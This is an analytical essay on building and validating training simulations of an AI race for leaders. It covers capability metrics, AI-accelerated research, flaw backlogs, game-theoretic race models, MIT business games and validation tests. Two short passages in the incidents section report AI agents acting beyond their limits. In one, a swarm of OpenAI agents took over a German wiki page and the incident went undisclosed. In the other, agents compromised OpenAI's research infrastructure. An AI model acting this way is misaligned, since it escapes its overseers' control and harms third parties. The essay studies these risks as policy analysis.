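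A simulation designer would have to choose between two measures of AI capability that currently disagree, pretraining loss and scores on a capability index. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this loss. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. At OpenAI, by contrast, METR estimates that loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching jump in capability. Researchers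 haven't agreed on why the two measures disagree.

Staff are easy to count, but a simulator in which staff numbers alone determine research speed would already be out of date. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time is weak evidence of the quality of the work, but in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

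### Flaws and public trust

Software flaws move from an undiscovered stock to a stock of known flaws waiting for a fix. The second stock can be counted and has recently grown a great deal. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software around the world in its first weeks of use, and that defenders now struggle more with patching flaws than with finding them.

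The inflow to the first stock is harder to estimate. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. If the number of flaws per line hasn't changed, and the reviewer catches a third of the flaws that used to get through, flaws still enter at more than five times the old rate (8 × ⅔). Both assumptions are shaky, and Anthropic says that lines of code overstate productivity.

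A company could estimate how many undiscovered flaws remain in its code with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search the same code independently. Suppose one finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team has found 40 per cent of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about 40 per cent of all of them. That puts the total at about 200, of which the teams have found 140 and about 60 remain. The method underestimates the total when some flaws are hard for everybody to find, and two AI models with similar training may well overlook the same ones.

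Public trust is less well understood. Pollsters regularly measure opinions about AI, but a simulation also needs estimates of how far trust would fall after a serious accident and how politicians would respond. No AI accident has yet been bad enough to show either, so executives planning for a public revolt are also guessing.

### Incidents and laws

A simulator of deployment needs an estimate of the time between an incident and its discovery. Estimates based on known incidents will be too short, because the incidents that take longest to find aren't in the record yet. Disclosure can further delay when an incident becomes public. Fortune (2026) reported evidence in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. If outsiders had not noticed, the event would be missing from any public data.

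The timing of laws is much better documented. Illinois signed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, about 18 months later. At the growth rate that Epoch AI measured, quarterly sales of AI computing power will roughly quadruple in that time. Anthropic says that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months, which would multiply it by more than 20 before the audits start. But this calculation begins when the law is signed. How long a legislature takes to respond to an incident, and whether it responds at all, remains a guess.

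Companies react faster. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release.

The next restriction shows why a simulator shouldn't assume that a safety measure simply slows development. On 7 August OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration*, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop.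 These figures imply that total allocation fell by only about 2 per cent.

Kaplan expects the same with pretraining. Limiting that phase alone could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) therefore propose limiting the share of its computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway speed-up of AI research by AI) by a year. The estimate depends on a model of that speed-up, which is among the least certain parts of the system.

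### How fast does AI speed up AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up to the September report, estimates how often the company's agents finished tasks from researchers without human intervention. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed over those months, so some of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

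Anthropic reports a different measure, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision. If Claude did this 26 per cent instantly and gave no help with anything else, the remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

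METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a bigger change. Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of this, which would mean Claude helps a good deal with the work it doesn't lead. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and METR ran no controlled experiment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported, less carefully, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago.

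The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through reinforcement learning and its agents were still too weak to have contributed to the speedup. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. The leading edge of the field has not sped up twice, so perhaps Anthropic just benefited from the same training method a year later.

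A new training method and AI assistance could each explain the same curve, but they lead to very different simulators. A new training method speeds up progress once, and the new pace then holds steady. If AI assistance caused the change, better models will bring the next improvement sooner, and progress will keep accelerating.

Staff surveys won't settle how much AI increases researchers' output. The median respondent among 130 Anthropic research employees estimated in March that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied on a staff survey and concluded that the answers provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging such effects.

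The mathematics of the loop comes down to one number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, defines it like this:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If r is above 1, each improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger one. Davidson charts progress after AI has automated the research, with the supply of chips fixed, and the curves for r above 1 shoot upwards within five to eight months. If r is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and progress fizzles out.

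Small choices about measurement can move r from one side of 1 to the other. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company's new algorithms look three times as efficient as last year's when it tests them at this year's larger scale, and 2.5 times as efficient when it tests them at last year's scale. Research effort grew 2.7-fold over the same year. The first measurement gives an r of 1.11 and the second gives 0.92. (Growth rates here are logarithms, so r is log 3 ÷ log 2.7 in the first case.) A simulator using the first value would show an explosion, while one using the second would show a fizzle. The second measurement is the right one for this purpose, because the number of chips would stay nearly constant during such an explosion. Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice and wants companies to publish the data needed to check this.

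AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Revenue and computing power

AI companies spend revenue on chips, use the chips to train and run better models, and earn more revenue from those models. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold in 2025, far faster than forecasters had expected. Epoch AI says that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year.

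These numbers are decent, but they come from a period of steep growth and don't show where demand will level off. Companies are also no longer paying for everything out of income. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 (listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Investors' expectations are therefore part of the feedback loop, and they can change much faster than a data centre can be cancelled.

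John Sterman, Rebecca Henderson and two co-authors modelled such a market in *Getting Big Too Fast* (2007). In their simulation, a firm's costs fall as it gains experience, which is the standard argument for cutting prices and expanding before a rival does. The strategy works when firms forecast demand well or can adjust capacity quickly. But when capacity takes time to build and managers assume recent growth will continue, the aggressive firm is left with too much capacity as the market saturates, and can lose more than it gained by being first. Paich and Sterman's students lost money in the same way. A designer could build this part of a simulator without settling the question of r, but would still have to guess the size of the eventual market.

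### Do rivals' releases really shorten testing?

This loop is central to most accounts of an AI race, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for safety evaluations that had once taken months, and its sources blamed competition. The same month, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That policy comes close to describing the loop, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has adjusted its requirements in response to a rival.

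Tests may have become shorter for other reasons. OpenAI said at the time that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. In August 2026, with rivals only months apart, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its hacking abilities, whereas a simple version of the loop predicts the opposite.

In principle, researchers could study whether competitors' releases shorten testing by recording, for each model, how many days the company tested it and whether a competitor had released something in the preceding weeks. Companies know how long they tested each model but rarely publish it. Outsiders may soon get better information, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give independent evaluators about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Even full data would cover only a few dozen major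 releases, which tend to come in clusters.

### Formal models of a race

Economists and philosophers have worked out how a race would unfold if the loop exists. The best-known attempt is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

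Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, gains and loses something:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ.
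- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives the central result:

s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 1, two teams and full enmity, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero, while five teams still face a 60 per cent chance.

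Surprisingly, letting all the teams see one another's capabilities can make the race in the model more dangerous. The leader then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team, and its safety becomes its lead divided by the enmity, e. Between two teams with µ = 1 the average lead is a third, so under full enmity the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Taken literally, this counts against publishing how close the competitors are, which Anthropic's measurements and the audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would more or less do. But the teams in the model can't make agreements. Larsen and Dean want disclosure so that companies can check whether the others are keeping to a limit, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

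Two of the model's three inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured e, and µ, which is how much a team's ability matters compared with what it gains by cutting corners, depends on the same unmeasured testing loop. Each team also chooses only once, so the model has no stocks or delays, and no team learns from an accident. It can show a leader why a small lead is dangerous, but not how a lead shrinks over time.

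In the safety-performance tradeoff model by Robert Trager and colleagues, competitors divide their effort between making a system safe and making it perform well. If safety takes less effort, they may shift some of the freed effort to performance, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster, and under some conditions total risk rises. A simulator in which every dollar of safety research lowers risk would leave out this effect.

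Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China, starting from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the outcome worse. Repetition often helps cooperation because players can punish cheating later, so that result must depend on the payoffs Root chose. When he adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI, cooperation becomes possible. The disagreement among RAND's players about first-mover advantage is close to a disagreement about whether leaders see themselves in the first of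 these games or the last.

### Interactive growth models

Some models of AI progress already let users change the assumptions and see the results. Epoch AI's GATE links investment in computing power to the share of work that AI can do, and then to economic growth. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, projects when AI will take over coding at a leading developer and how quickly research will go after that. Both cover the feedback loops through chips and research, but neither puts the user in charge of a company with a rival or includes a decision about how long to test.

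These simulations can still show users how much a result depends on one number. For example, a user might move a slider from a cautious value to a bold one and see the result shift by years. But users will be misled if they remember the default setting as a forecast.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would object to where such models put the delays. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. On their view, a simulator that goes straight from a capable model to a changed economy leaves out the slowest step.

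The objection is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools. It is weaker inside an AI company, which can hand research to its own agents without waiting for other institutions. But even there, people have to check the work. OpenAI released a large set of AI-produced mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. A simulator of the research loop would also need an estimate of how fast such checking can grow, and none of the published estimates of r include one.

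## What would a valid training simulation of an AI race need?

The published growth models leave out rivals and the decision about how long to test, so anyone building a training simulation would have to start by adding both. A model small enough to check on paper shows what else the simulation must contain. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real company.

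### One company and its backlog

A company writes more code every quarter, and the number of new security flaws grows with the code. In quarter t, 10 × 1.2^t new flaws enter the software. Security staff find and fix 10 a quarter. The rest pile up in an invisible backlog, and each quarter the number of incidents equals 2 per cent of that backlog.

Managers can count incidents but not hidden flaws, so they decide to hire once incidents exceed one a quarter. By then, 30 flaws are arriving each quarter. Assuming, generously, that managers can estimate this figure, they hire enough staff to bring total capacity to 30 fixes a quarter. The new staff start work four quarters later.

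| Quarter | New flaws | Fixed | Backlog at end | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 17 | 10 | 14 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 21 | 10 | 24 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 39 | 0.8 |
| 6 (alarm) | 30 | 10 | 59 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 36 | 10 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 43 | 10 | 118 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 52 | 10 | 160 | 3.2 |
| 10 (staff start) | 62 | 30 | 192 | 3.8 |

When the new staff start, the backlog is 160 and 62 flaws are arriving every quarter. The backlog grows by 32 in their first quarter, compared with 20 in the quarter of the alarm, even though the managers acted at once and matched their hiring to the flaws they saw. To hold the backlog at 160 in quarter 10, they would have had to order more than twice as much capacity as seemed necessary in quarter 6.

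If the flow of new flaws grows by 5 per cent a quarter instead of 20, the alarm comes in quarter 13, at a backlog of 56. By the time staff start in quarter 17, the backlog has grown only to 88, so waiting for the alarm is a tolerable policy in this company.

At the moment of the alarm, the two companies look almost the same to their managers, with 1.2 incidents a quarter at the first and 1.1 at the second. Over the next three quarters, the first company's backlog grows by 100 flaws and the second's by 32. The best clue to this difference is how quickly incidents have been rising, which a manager who looks only at the latest figure will miss. Two quarters before the alarm, the first company had 0.5 incidents a quarter and the second had 0.8.

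### Adding a rival

If a rival starts with the same amount of code as the company but grows it by 15 per cent a quarter instead of 20, the company will be about 41 per cent ahead after eight quarters, since (1.2 ÷ 1.15)^8 ≈ 1.41. This example treats the amount of code as a rough measure of how good each product is.

| | After 4 quarters | After 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Faster company's lead | 19% | 41% |
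| Its incidents so far | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Slower company's incidents so far | 0.7 | 4.7 |

After a year, the slower company can see what it has lost by being cautious. Its caution has prevented, on average, about a quarter of an incident, which nobody could notice. Sterman calls this pattern worse-before-better and says it is common among the policies that work best in complex systems.

If the slower company loses patience after that first year and also starts growing by 20 per cent, the gap stays at 19 per cent, and its backlog after eight quarters is 90 instead of 78. Its managers might reasonably accept the larger backlog to avoid falling further behind.

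How much a company gains from speed depends on factors the model leaves out. If a regulator halts the faster company for two quarters after a bad incident but leaves the slower one alone, the faster company grows in only six of the eight quarters. It ends at 2.99 times its original size, just behind the slower company's 3.06. After a halt of only one quarter, it would still finish well ahead. If instead the rival can copy the leader's knowledge after a one-quarter delay, the lead can never exceed 20 per cent, however long the leader races.

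### Who decides and what the computer calculates

Few people could guess the 160 in the table, and two facilitators would probably give different numbers. A training simulation therefore has to calculate how flaws, money and leads accumulate. Sceptical executives can also check a calculated figure by adding up the column, which they can't do with an umpire's opinion.

A person should play the rival. If a computer rival always grows by 15 per cent or retaliates by a formula, players learn to beat the rule it follows. World Climate also has people play the negotiators, while a computer model calculates how their decisions affect the climate.

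MIT has built several business simulators that show what human rivals add to the exercise. Sterman describes four of them in *Interactive Web-based Simulations for Strategy and Sustainability*. In Salt Seller, two to eight players run companies that sell road salt to towns. Each simulated year, players set their prices without knowing one another's, and the program calculates how much each company sold.

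In one two-player game, a player called Salty Dog kept its price high to invite the other to do the same. The other player undercut it year after year. In year 8 Salty Dog priced below cost as a punishment, and the rival went lower still. Salty Dog ended about $150 million down, and the rival lost roughly $300 million over the last four years. Another pair kept their prices close together, and each made more than $1 billion. Price wars are far more common in live classes. One student knew the sensible course but felt after a rival's price cut that "I had to retaliate".

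The student's remark describes something that no chart of the game could have taught. But a designer can't apply the lesson of Salt Seller directly to an AI race. Towns pay too much for salt when the companies hold back, whereas slower AI development may make the public safer or may delay a useful product.

Salt Seller can also hide the game's length by stopping at random after 5 to 20 rounds. Players who know which round is the last tend to undercut their rivals at the end, when nobody can retaliate. An AI simulation with an announced final quarter would encourage the same behaviour, and players might conclude that agreements always collapse.

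### Room for agreements

In Fishbanks, teams run fishing companies on a shared ocean, buy ships and decide where to send them. The fish stock renews itself, but only up to a limit. When eight teams of senior executives from a multinational company played, the starting fleet was about half the size the ocean could support. Fishing was very profitable, so everyone bought ships. By year 4 the teams had badly depleted the deep sea. They moved to the coast and quickly emptied that too. By year 7 fishing made no money, and by the end the fish stocks had collapsed and the teams were collectively deep in debt.

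Students at MIT did better in two other games. They foresaw the collapse and agreed to keep part of their fleets in harbour. The agreement worked less well in the game where the teams had built more ships, because each team was losing more money and had a stronger reason to cheat.

A simulation of an AI race should let players negotiate a slowdown in any quarter and leave them to work out the terms and how to check compliance. If the model is right, a group that waits until every company has data centres to pay for will find it harder to slow down than a group that starts early. In the fishing simulation Fishbanks, the instructor can run quotas and buy back boats if the players ask. The equivalents in an AI game might be an inspector who can verify how much computing power each company uses for training, or a government that compensates companies for the lost time.

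### Showing how the model works

Sterman cites studies of how political leaders think, which found almost no feedback loops in their mental maps. The leaders thought about particular decisions and their likely consequences, one at a time. A player who thinks this way could run the small model ten times, miss its feedback loops, and conclude that the security team was slow.

So the simulation has to show which parts affect which, as the transparent business simulators did. A full diagram of an AI race would overwhelm most people, and Richardson's *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models* recommends introducing a diagram in steps, with only about seven new items in each. For the small model, players could start with the backlog and its two flows, then see the hiring delay once they have seen what waiting does, and see the rival last.

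A simulation can show players its structure without showing them the numbers. Instructors who use MIT's simulators usually let players see the settings at first and hide them in later games. Sterman's reason is that in real life nobody knows such things as a competitor's strategy in advance. Hiding the settings also makes players practise the judgement a real manager needs. In the small model, a player who knows that growth is 20 per cent only has to do a sum, but one who doesn't must work out from a few incident reports whether it is 20 or 5 per cent.

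### Worlds in which racing pays

A simulation in which racing always ends badly would teach players only what its designer thinks of racing. Many executives would notice and stop taking it seriously, and the rest would learn a rule that fails when conditions change.

MIT's simulator of the solar panel industry, Eclipsing the Competition, handles this well. The player runs a manufacturer whose costs fall with experience, and can test the argument for growing fast. In the standard settings, competitors can't copy the company's know-how, they price cautiously, and no new companies enter the market. Aggressive growth works very well under these conditions, and the player has the lowest costs in the industry by 2023.

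In another game, know-how leaks to competitors within two years, competitors also cut prices, and new companies with better technology can enter. The same strategy loses $311 billion by 2025, though Sterman notes that the company would have gone bankrupt long before then.

Platform Wars, a simulation about video game consoles, shows a similar reversal. A player who sells consoles cheaply and subsidises games takes 95 per cent of the market and makes $2.8 billion when each game runs on only one console. With the same strategy, the player loses $2.3 billion and the competitor takes 90 per cent of the market when developers can move their games cheaply to the other console and the competitor is also aggressive.

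All of these settings have counterparts in AI. Leaking know-how is like rivals training on the leader's output, a new entrant is like a company releasing a good model for free, and games that move between consoles are like business customers who can switch AI models in an afternoon.

Variety also exposes bad habits that happen to work in some scenarios. If a manager in the small model forgets the staff already on order, as the Beer Game players forgot the beer they had on order, the manager orders the whole shortfall again every quarter. In the fast-growing company, this produces enough staff by quarter 13 to fix 130 flaws a quarter while 107 arrive, which is about right for a company with a large backlog to clear. Someone who had played only this version would have good reason to trust the habit. In the slow-growing company, the same habit produces enough staff by quarter 20 to fix 51 flaws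 a quarter when 27 arrive, so about half of them have nothing to do once the backlog is cleared.

### Several runs and a debrief

The experiments on practice and debriefs support having players fail once, discuss why, and try again. Three games with long discussions between them would fit into an afternoon, since Salt Seller allows two minutes per decision by default, and a twelve-quarter game at that pace takes 24 minutes.

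How players use repeated runs also matters. A virtual world makes controlled experiments possible, but, as Sterman points out, it doesn't force players to think scientifically. They can change several things at once and credit the result to whichever one they favour. Teams can also fall into groupthink or defend their mistakes, just as they do at work. A chief executive playing in front of subordinates has reason to blame the software for poor results.

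Two simple rules would help. Each player should write down a forecast of the backlog and the lead before a run starts, and should change only one decision between runs. The debrief then begins by comparing what players expected with what happened, which is harder to explain away than a score.

### Putting the small model through the standard tests

Barlas (1994), in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, defines validation as establishing confidence that a model is useful for its purpose. A model that is good for training may therefore be useless for forecasting. The small model is meant to teach managers what a delay does when a stock is growing, so the tests below cover only that purpose.

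Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, and his colleague Peter Senge published the classic list of tests for such models in 1980. Its 17 tests cover a model's structure, its behaviour and the policies it recommends. Sterman later condensed them into 12, which *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models* (Wakeland and Hoarfrost, 2005) phrases as simple questions. The small model does not pass all of them.

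| Test | What it asks | Result for the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary adequacy | Does the model include what matters? | Doubtful. Staff always fix 10 flaws, though AI now finds flaws as well as writing them. |
| Structure assessment | Do the parts connect as they do in reality? | A small failure. An incident reveals a flaw, which the company would then fix. Correcting this cuts the quarter-10 backlog from 160 to 153. |
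| Dimensional consistency | Do the units agree? | Yes, if "2 per cent" means per quarter. A monthly version would need 0.67 per cent. |
| Parameter assessment | Do the numbers mean something real, with sensible values? | Growth in code can come from company records. The 2 per cent is a guess. |
| Extreme conditions | Does it behave sensibly at the limits? | No. If new flaws stop, staff go on fixing 10 a quarter and the backlog falls below zero. |
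| Integration error | Does the size of the time step matter? | Yes. If growth is continuous, the backlog after quarter 6 is 49, and the alarm comes about five days later. |
| Behaviour reproduction | Does it match the real pattern? | Nobody can check the backlog. A company could check its incidents. |
| Behaviour anomaly | What changes if a part is removed? | If staff start after one quarter instead of four, the backlog at the start of quarter 10 is 100. |
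| Family member | Does it fit related cases? | Yes, with other growth rates. It should also fit known flaws that are waiting for a fix. |
| Surprise behaviour | Can the modeller explain unexpected results? | Yes. The backlog grows faster after help arrives because new flaws have doubled. |
| Sensitivity | Do the conclusions survive other plausible numbers? | Mostly. With incidents at 1 per cent of the backlog, the alarm comes in quarter 8 and the backlog reaches 276 before staff start. |
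| System improvement | Do people who use the model make better decisions? | Unknown until someone tries it on players. |

To prevent the negative backlog, the simulator needs a rule that staff can't fix flaws that don't exist. If players decide once a quarter, the five-day shift would delay both the alarm and the arrival of new staff by a whole round, so a real simulator should calculate in weeks even if players decide in quarters.

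The anomaly test is the most useful for teaching because it shows players that slow recruitment is only part of the problem. The backlog grows from 59 flaws when the alarm sounds to 160 when staff start. Cutting the delay to one quarter removes about 60 of the extra 101 flaws. The other 41 or so come from hiring for the current inflow while it keeps growing.

The boundary test is the most damaging. Suppose AI tools increase the number of flaws the company fixes by 20 per cent a quarter, enough to keep pace with new ones. No backlog forms, and the simulation no longer teaches its lesson. An executive who believes AI will do this has found a real weakness in the simulation, and a good version would include that assumption as a setting.

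Wakeland and Hoarfrost applied all 12 tests to a model of pressure inside the skull after a brain injury to see which were worth the effort. Sensitivity analysis took 37 hours, yielded few insights and led to no changes in the model. Testing extreme conditions took nine hours and checking whether the model worked for larger and smaller patients took two, and both revealed important limits. They scored the benefits themselves and used a single model, so the ranking is only a hint. Even so, an AI simulation could easily have hundreds of sensitivity charts and still contain a basic error, such as a backlog that can go negative.

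Barlas also insists on checking a model's structure before comparing its output with history, a principle modellers call "the right behaviour for the right reasons". His 1996 paper on validity keeps the same division between structure and output. Someone could match a company's rising incident count by assuming that attackers work harder every quarter and leaving out the company's backlog of flaws. The curve would fit, but players would learn to worry about hackers and ignore their own flaws.

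Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, calls a good fit with past data a weak test, since a modeller can make almost anything fit. He still thinks a model should pass it, partly because reviewers will dismiss one that doesn't. The historical record for an AI race is so short that passing would prove even less.

### Is it a good game as well as a good model?

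A simulation with human players needs tests that a spreadsheet doesn't. In 1971 John Raser proposed four criteria for games:

- Psychological realism means that players find the situation convincing enough to behave as they would in life.
- Structural validity means that the game's parts and their connections match those of the real system.
- Process validity means that what happens during play resembles what happens in reality.
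- Predictive validity means that the game can reproduce or forecast real outcomes.

Peters, Vissers and Heijne argued in 1998 that training games need to meet only the first three criteria, not predictive validity. This helps anyone designing an AI race simulation, because nobody could show that it predicts how a real race would go.

Used as a game, the small model has reasonable structural validity for one narrow topic, apart from the faults in the table. It has almost no psychological realism, because a spreadsheet doesn't put players under the pressure that real managers would face from a rival's launch and an impatient board. Its process validity depends on how the players behave. If they hire late, hide incidents and accuse one another of cheating, the resemblance to real companies is encouraging, but there is no such resemblance if they spend the session looking for a bug in the scoring.

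van Lankveld, Sehic and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Gaming Simulation Validity for Training Traffic Controllers*, show how to check these qualities with actual professionals. The Dutch railway organisation ProRail was about to remove 66 of the 250 track switches around Utrecht's main station, which would leave controllers far fewer ways to reroute trains. It gave 22 controllers an hour on a simulated version of the new layout, with screens like their own. They then answered 18 questions about how well the simulation matched their task and their workplace.

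Judging by the controllers' answers, the simulation's validity was between medium and good, even though the phone didn't work and the simulation left out safety procedures and conversations with drivers. Van Lankveld and colleagues conclude that a training game doesn't have to copy reality in every detail, but they warn that an invalid one could make controllers worse at their jobs.

The study collected opinions and didn't measure how the controllers performed once the switches were gone. An AI simulation would have the further problem that no executive has been through the end of an AI race. Utrecht's controllers had never worked with the new tracks, but they had routed trains through the same station for years and could tell if a simulated train behaved oddly. Executives can judge whether a game's meetings and deadlines feel right, but their approval is weak evidence that the later rounds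 are realistic.

### If nobody knows the real numbers

The main objection to building such a simulation is that it could do harm. Players would practise with guessed numbers until their responses became automatic, and simulation games tend to raise confidence more than knowledge. A minister who has won repeatedly in a badly built simulator may be less aware of how hard the race is to judge than one who has never played.

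The usual reply is that a simulation can teach a system's structure without forecasting its behaviour. Forrester argued in the 1960s that a precise model could be very revealing even with inaccurate numbers, because it showed what kinds of things could happen, and that modellers could improve the numbers later if the results seemed important.

The small model gives this reply some support. Changing the growth rate from 20 to 5 per cent, or halving or doubling the rate of incidents, moves the date of the alarm by one to seven quarters. But in every case, by the time the new staff start, the backlog is 1.6 to 3 times as large as when managers decided to hire them. A player could safely learn to ask how much worse things will be when help arrives, but would be mistaken to learn that the answer is 160.

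Not all modellers accept Forrester's argument. Richardson defends it, but reports that some of his colleagues now consider models without solid data unfit to publish. He also reports that Forrester's most famous works would have failed the entry rules of the field's 2017 conference. He suggests that modellers without data should run many different scenarios, try rival explanations and describe every run in real-world terms.

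He also suggests that confidence should grow each time a model does what people expect, which is poor advice for training simulations. Most people wrongly expect a backlog to shrink whenever the number of new flaws falls, and a model built on the same mistake would pass his test. A surprising result that people can then check by hand is much better evidence that they can learn something from the simulation.

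The reply is weaker where people disagree about the structure itself. Whether AI's contribution to research makes progress explode or fizzle out is a dispute about structure as much as numbers, and practising with one version of a simulation can't settle it. The cause of shorter testing is also a structural question. One version could treat rivals' releases as the cause, while another could draw on Rogelio Oliva's study of a commercial bank, which Sterman summarises. Busy staff there cut corners during peaks in demand, the shortcuts gradually became normal, and managers mistook the time saved for higher productivity. An AI company's testing could erode in the same way even without rivals.

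Forrester left the suburbs out of his model of urban decline. Had the simulated city not declined, he would have had to conclude that suburbs were essential to the problem, but it declined without them. A designer could similarly remove the rivals from an AI simulation and see whether testing still gets shorter. If it does, players have a reason to look inside their own company before blaming a competitor. The result would show that rivals aren't the only possible cause, but not what happens in real companies.

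Running several versions of a simulation still gives players an implicit forecast of how likely each outcome is. Eclipsing the Competition has a "Mystery Scenario" that picks the key settings at random, and an AI simulation could do the same, but someone has to choose the possible settings. If racing is a good strategy in three of the ten worlds that a group plays, many players will leave thinking that it is a good strategy about 30 per cent of the time, although that figure reflects only the designer's choices. Telling them so may not be enough, since they will remember the games better than the warning.

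A designer could give different groups different mixtures of worlds and let them compare notes. Players could also bet, a few quarters into each game, on which kind of world they are in, and say what evidence convinced them. Betting would exercise a skill that doesn't depend on the mixture, but leaders would still get no practice in recognising a world the designer hadn't thought of.

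## How could one test whether it works on leaders?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of an AI race exercise, with or without a computer model. But researchers have run trials of other kinds of training with mayors, colonels and civil servants, and their methods solve many of the practical problems of testing leaders.

### Three ways to spend an afternoon

A good trial would have three groups spend equal time on the same subject. The first would play several runs of the simulator, with debriefs in between. The second would get a lecture on stocks, delays and rivals, with worked examples and time for questions. The third would do a tabletop exercise on the same race, in which a facilitator decides what happens without using a model.

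If the simulator group does better than the lecture group, playing teaches leaders something that a lecture doesn't. If it does better than the tabletop group, the simulator's calculations teach them something that role-play alone doesn't. Outperforming a group that did nothing would be easier, but would only show that an afternoon of teaching is better than none.

Organisers should randomise by session rather than by individual, because people in the same room influence one another and share a facilitator. The same facilitators should lead all three kinds of session. Otherwise, a skilled facilitator could make a weak method look effective.

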